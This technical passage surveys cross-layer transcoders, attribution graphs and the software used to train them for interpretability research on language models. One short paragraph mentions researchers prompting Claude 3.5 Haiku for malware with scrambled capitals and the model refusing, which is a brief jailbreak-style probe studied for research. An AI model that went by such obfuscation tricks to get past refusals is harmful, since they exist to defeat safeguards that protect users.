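The sum in the second equation makes the layers depend on each other. Suppose MLP 3 writes 5 units in a certain direction on some token. A feature from layer 1 might supply 3 of them, one from layer 2 might supply 1.5, and one from layer 3 might supply 0.4, which leaves an error of 0.1. If training changes the first contribution, the other two have to adjust. The layers of a CLT therefore have to train together, unlike ordinary per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which can train one at a time.

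### What the SAE recipe did not cover

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes more compute and memory to train than a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), mostly because it has more decoders. For n layers with equal numbers of features, PLTs need n encoder matrices and n decoder matrices. A CLT also needs n encoder matrices, but it needs n(n + 1)/2 decoder matrices, roughly n/2 times as many as the PLTs.

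In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. With 65,536 features per layer, each matrix has about 134 million entries. The CLT has 152 matrices and 20.4 billion parameters, while PLTs of the same width would have 32 matrices and 4.3 billion parameters in total. The language model itself has little more than one billion parameters.

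Training needs several times as much memory as the parameters alone, because the usual optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages for each parameter. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues advise that the parameters can stay in 16-bit precision but the averages generally need 32 bits for stable training. At those settings, the Llama CLT would need about 204 GB before counting activations, which is more than two 80 GB GPUs can hold.

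The activations are a problem too. An SAE needs one vector per token, but a CLT needs the input and output of every MLP for the same token. For a billion tokens of Llama 3.2 1B, this comes to

10⁹ tokens × 16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 131 terabytes

which agrees with the figure of over 130 TB that Lindsey and colleagues report. Groups without that much storage can keep a buffer of a million or more tokens and refill it during training, or compute activations as they go and store none.

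Computing activations on the fly makes them hard to shuffle, and researchers disagree about how much shuffling matters. Ameisen and colleagues kept the shuffling step from SAE training because results were significantly worse without it. Lindsey and colleagues found that shuffling made training more stable but had minimal impact on the final dictionary, perhaps because large batches already mix enough contexts.

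A CLT of useful size does not fit on one GPU, so researchers divide its features among many. In Ameisen and colleagues' system, each training step goes as follows:

1. Every GPU receives the input and target activations.
2. It computes a partial prediction from the features it holds.
3. An operation called an all-reduce adds up the partial predictions and gives every GPU the total.
4. Each GPU uses the total to update its own features.

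Each GPU does as much arithmetic for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as it would for a per-layer transcoder (PLT), because it holds the same number of parameters. But the CLT needs n times the network bandwidth, because its prediction covers all n layers instead of one.

Gao and colleagues had already written sparse kernels for TopK SAEs, which are low-level GPU routines that save computation by skipping inactive features. These should help a CLT even more, since most of its parameters are in the decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that the kernels could cut computation by a factor of up to n/2, but did not implement them. One complication was that JumpReLU's substitute gradient also reaches some inactive features, though they thought it plausible that this was unimportant.

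They also did not try dividing the decoder by output dimension instead of by feature. With that division, each GPU could compute its share of the error on its own, and the GPUs would exchange only the active features. For Llama 3.2 1B, a hundred active features take 200 numbers per token, an index and a value for each, compared with 32,768 for a prediction for all layers.

| Part of the training system | SAE | CLT | Verdict |
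|---|---|---|---|
| Token shuffling | Standard | Standard, though perhaps dispensable | Kept |
| Loss | Error at one site plus a sparsity penalty | Errors summed over layers; penalty on joined decoder vectors | Adapted |
| Activation collection | One site | Input and output of every MLP | Adapted |
| Sparse kernels | Written for TopK SAEs | Unused by Anthropic in 2025, adopted by others | Adapted |
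| Communication between GPUs | One layer's prediction | All layers' predictions, or only the active features | Rebuilt |

### Costs and results in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train CLTs on two open models, assuming the GPU ran at half its peak speed. For Gemma 2 2B, training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long. The additional features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the larger model's width and depth account for the rest. Smaller groups have to train smaller CLTs. The one in *Chessformer* (2026) covers only two layers of a chess model, partly because of limited compute.

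Anthropic trained CLTs of several sizes on its 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the results for the largest on each:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Normalized reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 3 billion | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

The Haiku CLT had three times as many features and over five times as much training data, yet its error was almost twice as large. On both models, though, larger dictionaries reduced the error, and their features scored better on automated tests of interpretability.

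When the largest CLT replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the top token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the researchers used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

The CLTs outperformed PLTs on error, sparsity and interpretability, and both did much better than the model's own neurons with small activations set to zero. The neuron baseline was weak because it lacked the trained linear correction that neurons needed to compete with transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's later tests.

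The comparison between cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also depends on how researchers account for the CLT's extra decoders. A CLT takes more compute to train per feature but needs fewer features in total. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others.

### The GPT-2 sweep

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a broader comparison in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. They trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 for 100 million tokens each. They used 32,768 features per layer for CLTs and 131,072 for PLTs, so that both had about the same number of parameters. They compared the transcoders mainly by replacement score, on 260 prompts.

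Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally scored somewhat higher than per-layer transcoders (PLTs), even though the PLTs had four times as many features. The CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK were all reasonable activation functions.

Several experiments tested smaller candidates to replace the cross-layer transcoder. One was the skip transcoder, whose linear path at each later layer passes on a transformed copy of what an early feature writes. This gives the feature something like a decoder at every later layer, without the parameters that separate decoders would add.

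On GPT-2, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs but did not improve their replacement score. The linear path carries forward the errors of earlier layers along with their features. All of its output counts towards reconstruction, but only the part that comes from features counts towards the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, though less than using a CLT did.

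The researchers also tried sharing weights. In an "incremental" CLT, a feature has one encoder and one decoder at each layer, and its activation is the running total of what its encoders have detected so far. This needs only 2n matrices and no more computation than PLTs. Incremental CLTs scored about as well as PLTs of the same size. With a skip connection, they matched ordinary CLTs, though the researchers were still investigating this result. In another version, a feature writes the same vector to every layer, with a learned scale and offset for each layer. This version did no better than the incremental one. That fits the earlier finding that crosscoder features change direction from layer to layer.

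Another experiment fine-tuned a skip PLT to keep the model's predictions closer to the original ones when transcoders replaced all the MLPs. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, with almost no change in reconstruction error, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The drop is small and comes from a single dictionary, but it shows that bringing predictions closer to the original ones does not guarantee that features explain more of the computation that produces them.

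### Cheaper training since

By 2026, other groups had implemented both optimizations that Ameisen and colleagues left out. Draye and colleagues trained their Llama CLT on 300 million tokens in 17 hours with eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Their code starts with ordinary matrix multiplication and switches to a sparse kernel once few enough features are active. For a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, the sparse kernel becomes faster once the number of active features falls to about 100, which happened a third of the way through the Llama CLT's training.

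They also reduced the stored activations from about 20 TB to 4 TB by rounding each number to 8 bits and compressing the files. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5%, which is large for data that the CLT is supposed to reproduce. The run wasn't especially efficient either. It used about four times the 33 GPU-hours you get by scaling down the Gemma 2 2B estimate by the number of features and tokens.

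Zhuo and colleagues timed the two optimizations separately for their cross-layer TopK CLT, on 128 GPUs.

| Training system | Time per step | Computation | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder divided by feature | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s |
| Decoder divided by output dimension | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s |
| The same, with the fastest sparse kernel | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s |

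Dividing the decoder differently nearly halved the time, and the kernel brought the total speedup to 2.9 times, far below the theoretical limit of about 18 times for a 36-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is partly because a sparse kernel has to fetch decoder vectors from memory separately for each token, while ordinary matrix multiplication can reuse them across tokens.

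TopK suits this system because it fixes the number of active features, so the amount of data each GPU will receive is known in advance. TopK also left fewer features dead after training (3.2%, compared with 41.2% for JumpReLU).

Improving accuracy still takes a lot of compute. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. This estimate is rough because they tested only a fourfold range of sizes, but faster training steps alone are unlikely to eliminate the remaining error.

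### Deep circuits rewritten as shallow ones

An early CLT feature can write directly to late layers, so it can bypass steps that the model actually performs. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argued that common sparsity penalties reward this bypassing.

Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful CLT uses one feature that reads A and writes B, and another that reads B and writes C. A CLT could instead use a single feature that reads A and writes both B and C. If every activation is 1 and every decoder vector has length 1, the two solutions cost the following:

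| Sparsity mechanism | Two features in sequence | One feature that writes both |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, counting active features | 2 | 1 |
| L1 with joined decoder length | 2 | 1.41 |
| tanh with joined decoder length, c = 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

All three favor the shortcut. The researchers suggest using the crosscoder's summed decoder lengths instead. With an L1 penalty, this would raise the shortcut's penalty to 2 and remove its advantage. With tanh, it would make almost no difference in this example, because tanh has levelled off and tanh(8) is still about 1.

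To show that training finds such shortcuts, the researchers hand-built a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP computes the two XORs with four neurons, and the second combines the results with one neuron. They then trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs.

The CLT reproduced both MLPs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table: four of them detected the four inputs for which the formula is true, and wrote both the XOR results and the final answer. In the real network, the second MLP needs the output of the first, and cutting that connection breaks the computation. The PLTs, which could not write to later layers, recovered both steps.

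A lookup table is unusually small when there are only sixteen possible inputs. A formula with ten XORs would need only 21 neurons in the two-step circuit, but a lookup table would need 1,024 entries for the true cases alone, and a dictionary might not have room for them. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not how many exist, and only one of these entries would be active at a time. A larger dictionary could therefore make the lookup table easier to learn.

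The researchers call their evidence from language models preliminary. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while comparable PLTs had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the PLTs' contribution came from all depths.

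They also examined how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software license, at the point where a list of verbs ends with "sell". The PLTs had features that fired on lists of present-tense verbs in many contexts. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented license. They found no equivalent features in the CLT, whose graph suggested pure memorization, while the PLTs suggested that the model combines a general grammatical rule with some memorized text.

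Not every CLT has so much of its activity in the first layer. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, the number of active features peaked in layer 16 of 36, although layer 3 had 13.8 active features, more than expected given its low reconstruction error. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the number generally rose through the model and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The concentration in GPT-2 Small may therefore depend on the model or the training setup, but these results do not rule out shortcuts between later layers.

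Ameisen and colleagues had described the same risk in their original paper. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph showed a long chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the CLT graph replaced with features in layer 1. But the PLT graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT graph did not show this interaction. If it occurs in the real model, the CLT misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

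### The case for cross-layer features

Disagreement between a CLT and a PLT does not show which is wrong. When several layers compute one feature together, the PLT graph is misleading because it shows a sequence of steps where the model has only one step.

PLTs can also imitate an MLP by the wrong mechanism. In a toy example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, ordinary transcoders diverge from a network that computes absolute values. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians and found that six public PLTs for Gemma 3 matched the late MLPs less well than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons did, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. The license experiment is more convincing than a comparison of graphs because suppressing the PLT features changed the real model's output.

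Intervention experiments also support CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the real model and compared the effects with the predictions of their CLT-based version of the model for the same prompt. The predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. These results support short-range claims based on a CLT better than claims about a whole path.

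Merging repeated features makes circuits easier to trace. If a PLT misses one feature in a long chain, the researcher cannot follow the chain any further back. A CLT avoids this problem when it represents the chain as one feature.

Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* criticises earlier methods for treating each layer independently. Its CLTs recovered 82–89% of a protein model's performance on classification and function prediction. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs matched or only slightly outperformed PLTs on an image model.

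A compromise would be to let each feature write only to its own layer and the next few. In a 36-layer model, a limit of five layers in total would reduce the decoder matrices from 666 to 170. It would also prevent the longest shortcuts. However, a feature could still skip steps within its range, and a concept that persists through the whole model would again need several features. Lindsey and colleagues list this among the open questions about making CLTs more efficient without making them worse.

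## Attribution graphs and the circuit methods behind them

A CLT or a set of per-layer transcoders supplies the features for explaining a prediction, but dozens of features are active on every token, and many have little to do with the output. An attribution graph shows which features led to the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs in 2025, largely from methods that other researchers had developed for SAEs and early transcoders.

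### Circuits made of SAE features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, then treated each active feature as a node in a graph of the model's computation.

To find the nodes that matter, they compared pairs of prompts that call for different outputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's effect is the change in m on the first prompt when the feature takes the activation it has on the second. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Cunningham and colleagues had worked in a similar way, setting features to zero one at a time, which Hanna and colleagues consider expensive even for small models. Marks and colleagues instead estimated all the effects together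 from the gradient of m:

effect ≈ gradient × (new activation − old activation)

For example, if a feature's activation is 2 on "The teacher" and 0.5 on "The teachers", and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is −0.4 × (0.5 − 2) = 0.6 in favor of "are". A single gradient underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, so the researchers evaluated it at ten points between the two activations.

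The SAEs did not reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues gave this missing part its own nodes, so the graph covers the whole computation and shows how much of it the features don't capture.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its circuits on subject-verb agreement by setting everything outside a circuit to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes in an SAE circuit preserved most of it, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The comparison gives the SAE circuits an advantage, because each of their error nodes is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The hand-annotated circuit had 86 nodes and preserved only 21% of the performance.

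Even so, the features were precise enough to be useful. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender predicted the answer perfectly. Removing the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered its agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

These effects are estimates because the MLPs between the features are nonlinear. Transcoders remove that obstacle. In 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* both used them to analyze circuits. In the second paper, Ge, Zhu and colleagues used transcoders for the MLPs of GPT-2 Small and kept SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs. They discarded the error nodes because nobody can interpret them.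 In the remaining graph, the output is exactly the sum of the contributions from the starting nodes, so they could measure how much a circuit explains without running the model again.

Ameisen and colleagues combined parts of all three methods.

| Part of the graph | Earlier version | Version of Ameisen and colleagues | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention patterns | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) | The same | Kept |
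| Error nodes | SAE errors, in Marks and colleagues | Transcoder errors | Adapted |
| Edges between features | One decoder vector per feature, in both 2024 transcoder methods | One decoder vector per layer | Adapted |
| Pruning | Cut-offs for separate nodes, edges or steps | Influence over all paths to the output | Rebuilt |

### From a prompt to a graph

The researcher first runs the unmodified model on one prompt and records the attention patterns, the MLP outputs and the activation of every transcoder feature. Each MLP output is then replaced with the sum of its features' contributions and an error term for the part they don't reconstruct. With the error terms included, the rewritten model produces exactly the same activations and output as the original, but only on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this rewritten model the local replacement model.

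Next, the researcher holds the other nonlinear parts of the model fixed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* separates an attention head into a "QK circuit", which determines how much each token attends to each earlier one, and an "OV circuit", which determines what the head copies from those tokens. With the attention pattern fixed, copying is linear. The researcher also fixes the scale of the normalization before each layer, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation function.

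A feature's score before its activation function is now a sum of separate contributions, and each contribution becomes an edge. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

edge = aₛ × Σₗ (dₛₗ · Jₗeₜ)

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛₗ is the vector that s writes to layer l, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The matrix Jₗ carries eₜ back through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads to layer l at the source's token position. The sum covers every layer from the source's own to the last one before the target reads the stream. If s has activation 2 and writes to two layers, and the dot products are 0.3 and 0.2, the edge is 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. With ordinary transcoders, the sum has one term, which gives the formula that Dunefsky and colleagues used.

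Software avoids calculating the matrices by placing eₜ where the target reads the stream and running a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Stop-gradients block the pass at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization terms, so it follows only direct, linear routes. At each earlier node, the software takes the dot product of the result with what that node writes. For an output token, the starting vector is the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector over all tokens. The model uses a token's unembedding vector to compute its score, or logit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes these steps in detail.

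One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of active features. The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model has 88 active features per token, which gives a 20-token prompt 1,760 feature nodes. Even short prompts can have millions of edges. For longer prompts, the software can start from the output and compute edges only for the nodes that seem most important so far.

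### Influence and pruning

Dunefsky and colleagues kept the graph small by retaining only the strongest contributions at each step back from the target. Ge and colleagues estimated each node's effect on the output during the backward pass and immediately removed nodes below a threshold. On 20 prompts, this preserved more of the output than removing nodes after the pass. However, removing weak connections one at a time can lose a feature that contributes a little along many paths. Ameisen and colleagues therefore scored each node by its total influence along all paths.

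Computing a node's influence on the output starts with taking the absolute value of each edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and the node's total influence is the sum over all paths from it to the output.

An invented example graph has one token, one feature F, one error node and one output. The output gets 0.75 of its input from F and 0.25 directly from the token. F gets 0.6 of its input from the token and 0.4 from the error node.

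token: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70

error node: 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30

For a real graph, the calculation uses a matrix A of rescaled edges. A² contains the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three, and so on, so the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If there are several candidate output tokens, the researchers weight each by its probability.

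Every path back from the output ends at a token or an error node, so the influence of the tokens and the errors adds up to 1. The tokens' share is the replacement score, which is 0.70 in this example. The completeness score is less strict. It is the average share of each node's direct inputs that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. The output has no error inputs, so its share is 1, and its weight is also 1. F has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 0.75, so the completeness score is (1 + 0.75 × 0.6) ÷ 1.75, or about 0.83.

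Neither score distinguishes support from suppression, because both ignore the signs of the edges. If F adds 3 to the output's score and the token subtracts 1, the rescaled edges are still 0.75 and 0.25. High influence shows that a node takes part in the calculation, but a researcher has to check the original edges to see whether it supports or suppresses the output.

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and, by default, keeps those that account for about 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its weight by its target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that account for about 98% of their total score. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Pruned nodes count as errors when the researchers recalculate the graph's scores. If F were pruned, the invented graph would have a replacement score of only 0.25.

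The following results are for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, the graph is less than a quarter of its size at 0.95, but its completeness is 0.17 lower. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to balance readability against coverage. A person still has to combine related features into supernodes before the graph is clear, and the scores do not measure how much that step leaves out.

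### What the scores show about CLTs

Ameisen and colleagues also used these measures to compare CLTs with PLTs. They give the following figures for dictionaries of 10 million features on the 18-layer model:

| Dictionary | Average path length | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length is the average number of edges between the tokens and the output, weighted by influence. In the invented graph, it is (0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 2) ÷ 0.70, or about 1.6.

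These numbers most likely describe two individual prompts, although Ameisen and colleagues do not say so explicitly. They appear beside links to individual graphs, one pair for an analogy about capital cities and the other for a sentence from a patent document. Separate plots show averages over 260 prompts, which also favor CLTs. The direction of the result is therefore secure, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 may apply to only one prompt.

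The CLT and the PLTs have almost the same completeness score, which suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score comes mainly from its shorter paths. If about 80% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, then the share over the CLT's 2.3 steps is 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60. For the PLTs, 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40. Both results are close to the reported replacement scores, but this is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

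A CLT's shortcuts pass through fewer nodes and so collect fewer errors, which raises the replacement score even if the model performs the steps they skip. The score measures how much of the graph consists of features, and researchers need experiments on the original model to test whether those features work as the graph suggests.

### Testing a graph on the real model

The local replacement model matches the original by construction because the error terms correct for every difference, so the match isn't evidence that the two compute the output in the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph.

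On 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero, one at a time. A feature's influence, which includes its indirect paths to the output, predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did. Much of a graph's value lies in these indirect paths. They also measured how much removing one feature changed the activation of another. Across pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and this effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order.

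Part of this agreement probably comes from the method itself. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost the same linear calculation as the edge in the graph. They acknowledge that interventions are nearly certain to confirm direct edges. If feature A activates B and B activates C, the informative test is whether suppressing A also weakens C.

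Features that write to many layers complicate even this test. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and what it writes to layer 3 depends partly on what it wrote to layer 2, a researcher who changes both while the model runs may count the same effect twice. To avoid this, researchers can use "constrained patching", in which they calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed over a range of layers, and let the model run normally afterwards. The result depends on the range, and in their acronym case study Ameisen and colleagues used the range with the largest effect on the output. They also often had to push features well below zero. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of a "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to see a clear effect.

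The interventions still revealed specific mechanisms. On "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one group of features for the last digits and another for the approximate size of the numbers. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9, while the tens digit stayed the same. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. The graph identified the separate pathways correctly, but it could not be used to reliably predict how each intervention would change the answer.

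Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen tested a longer chain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the graph for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model contains features for "accountant". These activate features that promote "a" or "an", which then lead to "an". Across many such prompts, setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when all other features were held fixed, so the features for the planned word act largely through intermediate features, as the graph indicates. The interventions had almost no effect on prompts where the correct word was "a", which is the more common article anyway.

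The local replacement model's predictions become less reliable with each layer after a change. Its effects differ from the original model's even more in size than in direction, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the fixed normalization is responsible, since the original model rescales a disturbance and the local replacement model doesn't. PLTs had broadly similar errors in direction. Their errors in size were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster. A rank correlation of 0.72 is compatible with these errors, because the effects in a graph can be in roughly the right order even when their sizes are wrong.

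### Causes that do not appear

For some prompts, an attribution graph offers almost nothing to test. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT had seen little text of this kind in training. Error nodes show where the CLT failed to reconstruct the model's activity, but they don't explain the missing part.

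A graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people and subjects suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Marks and colleagues had already built such prompt pairs into their method, whereas an attribution graph needs only one prompt.

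The largest omission comes from fixing the attention patterns. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. Its attribution graph shows edges from features for "Sally" to the output "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt", which is the central step in induction.

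The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that fires after the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed they were important. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which fixed attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

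### Bringing attention back

Ge and colleagues had already traced an induction circuit in 2024, including the reason for the attention. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that attends and the one it attends to. If both streams are sums of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ fₚ fᵣ (dₚ · Wdᵣ)

Here fₚ and dₚ are the activation and decoder vector of a feature at the attending position, fᵣ and dᵣ are those of a feature at the other position, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, suppose that a feature for "Aunt" at the last word has an activation of 2, and a feature for "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally" has an activation of 3. If the fixed term is 0.5, this pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

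Ge and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small predicts the second "M" in a sentence where "WebM" appears twice. Features for the first "M" supplied most of the activation of the feature that promotes "M". One of them contributed 35% and seven others another 33%. A graph with fixed attention also captures this part. They then attributed the attention score and found that the strongest pairs joined a feature for "Web" at the current token with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the first "M". They traced the second feature back to an earlier head that attends to the preceding token.

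The method explains the score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The number of pairs is also a practical problem. If features in earlier layers have made 1,000 contributions to the stream at each position, one attention score in a single head involves a million pairs. A model may also spread one attention behavior over several heads, so that no single head's pairs fully explain it.

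Hanna and colleagues mention later work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that returns to SAEs, adding them for attention or the residual stream to transcoder circuits. SAEs suit this purpose because an attention head reads the state of the residual stream at a position, and an SAE describes that state. With 50 active SAE features at each of the two positions, only 2,500 feature pairs would remain. Once both streams are broken into features, the formula above gives the attention score exactly, apart from the SAE's errors.

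Ge and colleagues' group, OpenMOSS, instead built a replacement for the attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which has thousands of heads much simpler than the original layer's, only a few of them active at a time. Each head can write in only one direction, as an SAE feature does. Lorsa is meant to separate behaviors that the original heads mix or share, much as an SAE separates the concepts that neurons mix. Its heads included cleaner, more specific versions of known types such as induction heads and "successor heads", which continue sequences like the days of the week.

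Lorsa does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP, adapting the SAE's idea to a component that works across tokens. Researchers still have to analyse the new heads' attention scores to explain why each head attends where it does, though this should be easier if each head has only one function.

Fixed attention remains common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds its graphs with the same frozen nonlinearities, using the circuit-tracer library. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does so with transcoders trained for Gemma 3 4B, which processes both images and text. The vision-language study also prunes its graphs more simply, by removing every edge whose strength is below a fixed value. That rule can keep a strong edge that the influence score would have ranked low because it leads into a feature that hardly affects the output.

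## Training libraries and released dictionaries

To make an attribution graph, a researcher needs code that computes the graph and a trained dictionary for every MLP in the model. By 2025, SAE researchers had published several training libraries and large sets of trained weights. Some later projects imported one of these libraries. Others copied and modified code, or wrote their own after reading a write-up or getting advice from people who had done the work before.

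### Training transcoders with SAE code

A transcoder differs from an SAE mainly in its target, so an SAE library needs little new code to train one. The OpenMOSS library uses the same kind of configuration for both. One setting specifies where in the model to read the input activations, and another specifies where to read the target. If the two settings are different locations, such as the input and output of the same MLP, the library trains a transcoder instead of an SAE.

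The library dictionary_learning, by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, offered an early form of transcoder training, called "MLP stretchers", before the first paper on transcoders appeared. Its maintainers keep each SAE type in a single file of about 350 lines so that researchers can easily add their own types.

EleutherAI, which develops the library sparsify, was training transcoders by January 2025, when Paulo and colleagues compared them with SAEs. It released a separate library, clt-training, for CLTs. A CLT trains on the inputs and outputs of all the MLPs together, so a second location setting would not have been enough. Johnny Lin, who leads Neuronpedia, announced clt-training in August 2025, and *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes it as optimized for groups with few GPUs.

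SAELens has stayed closer to its original purpose. It belongs to Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia. In April 2026, its training guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, covered seven SAE architectures but no transcoders, crosscoders or CLTs. The library's configuration has one setting for where to read activations, while a transcoder needs two. Version 6, which *sae-lens* (2025) dates to July 14, 2025, gave each SAE architecture its own class and separated the trainer from the code that runs the language model. According to the SAELens migration guide, one aim was to make the library easier to extend, but someone would still have to write the code to support transcoders, crosscoders or CLTs.

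### Code that researchers copied

Dunefsky and colleagues got around the missing setting by training their transcoders with a modified copy of Joseph Bloom's SAE library. The open replication of Anthropic's crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B reused less SAE library code. It was adapted from Neel Nanda's crosscoder code, which has its own short trainer and data buffer. The buffer includes one function from SAELens, credited in a comment.

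That function rescales activations before training:

scale = √d ÷ (average length of the activation vectors)

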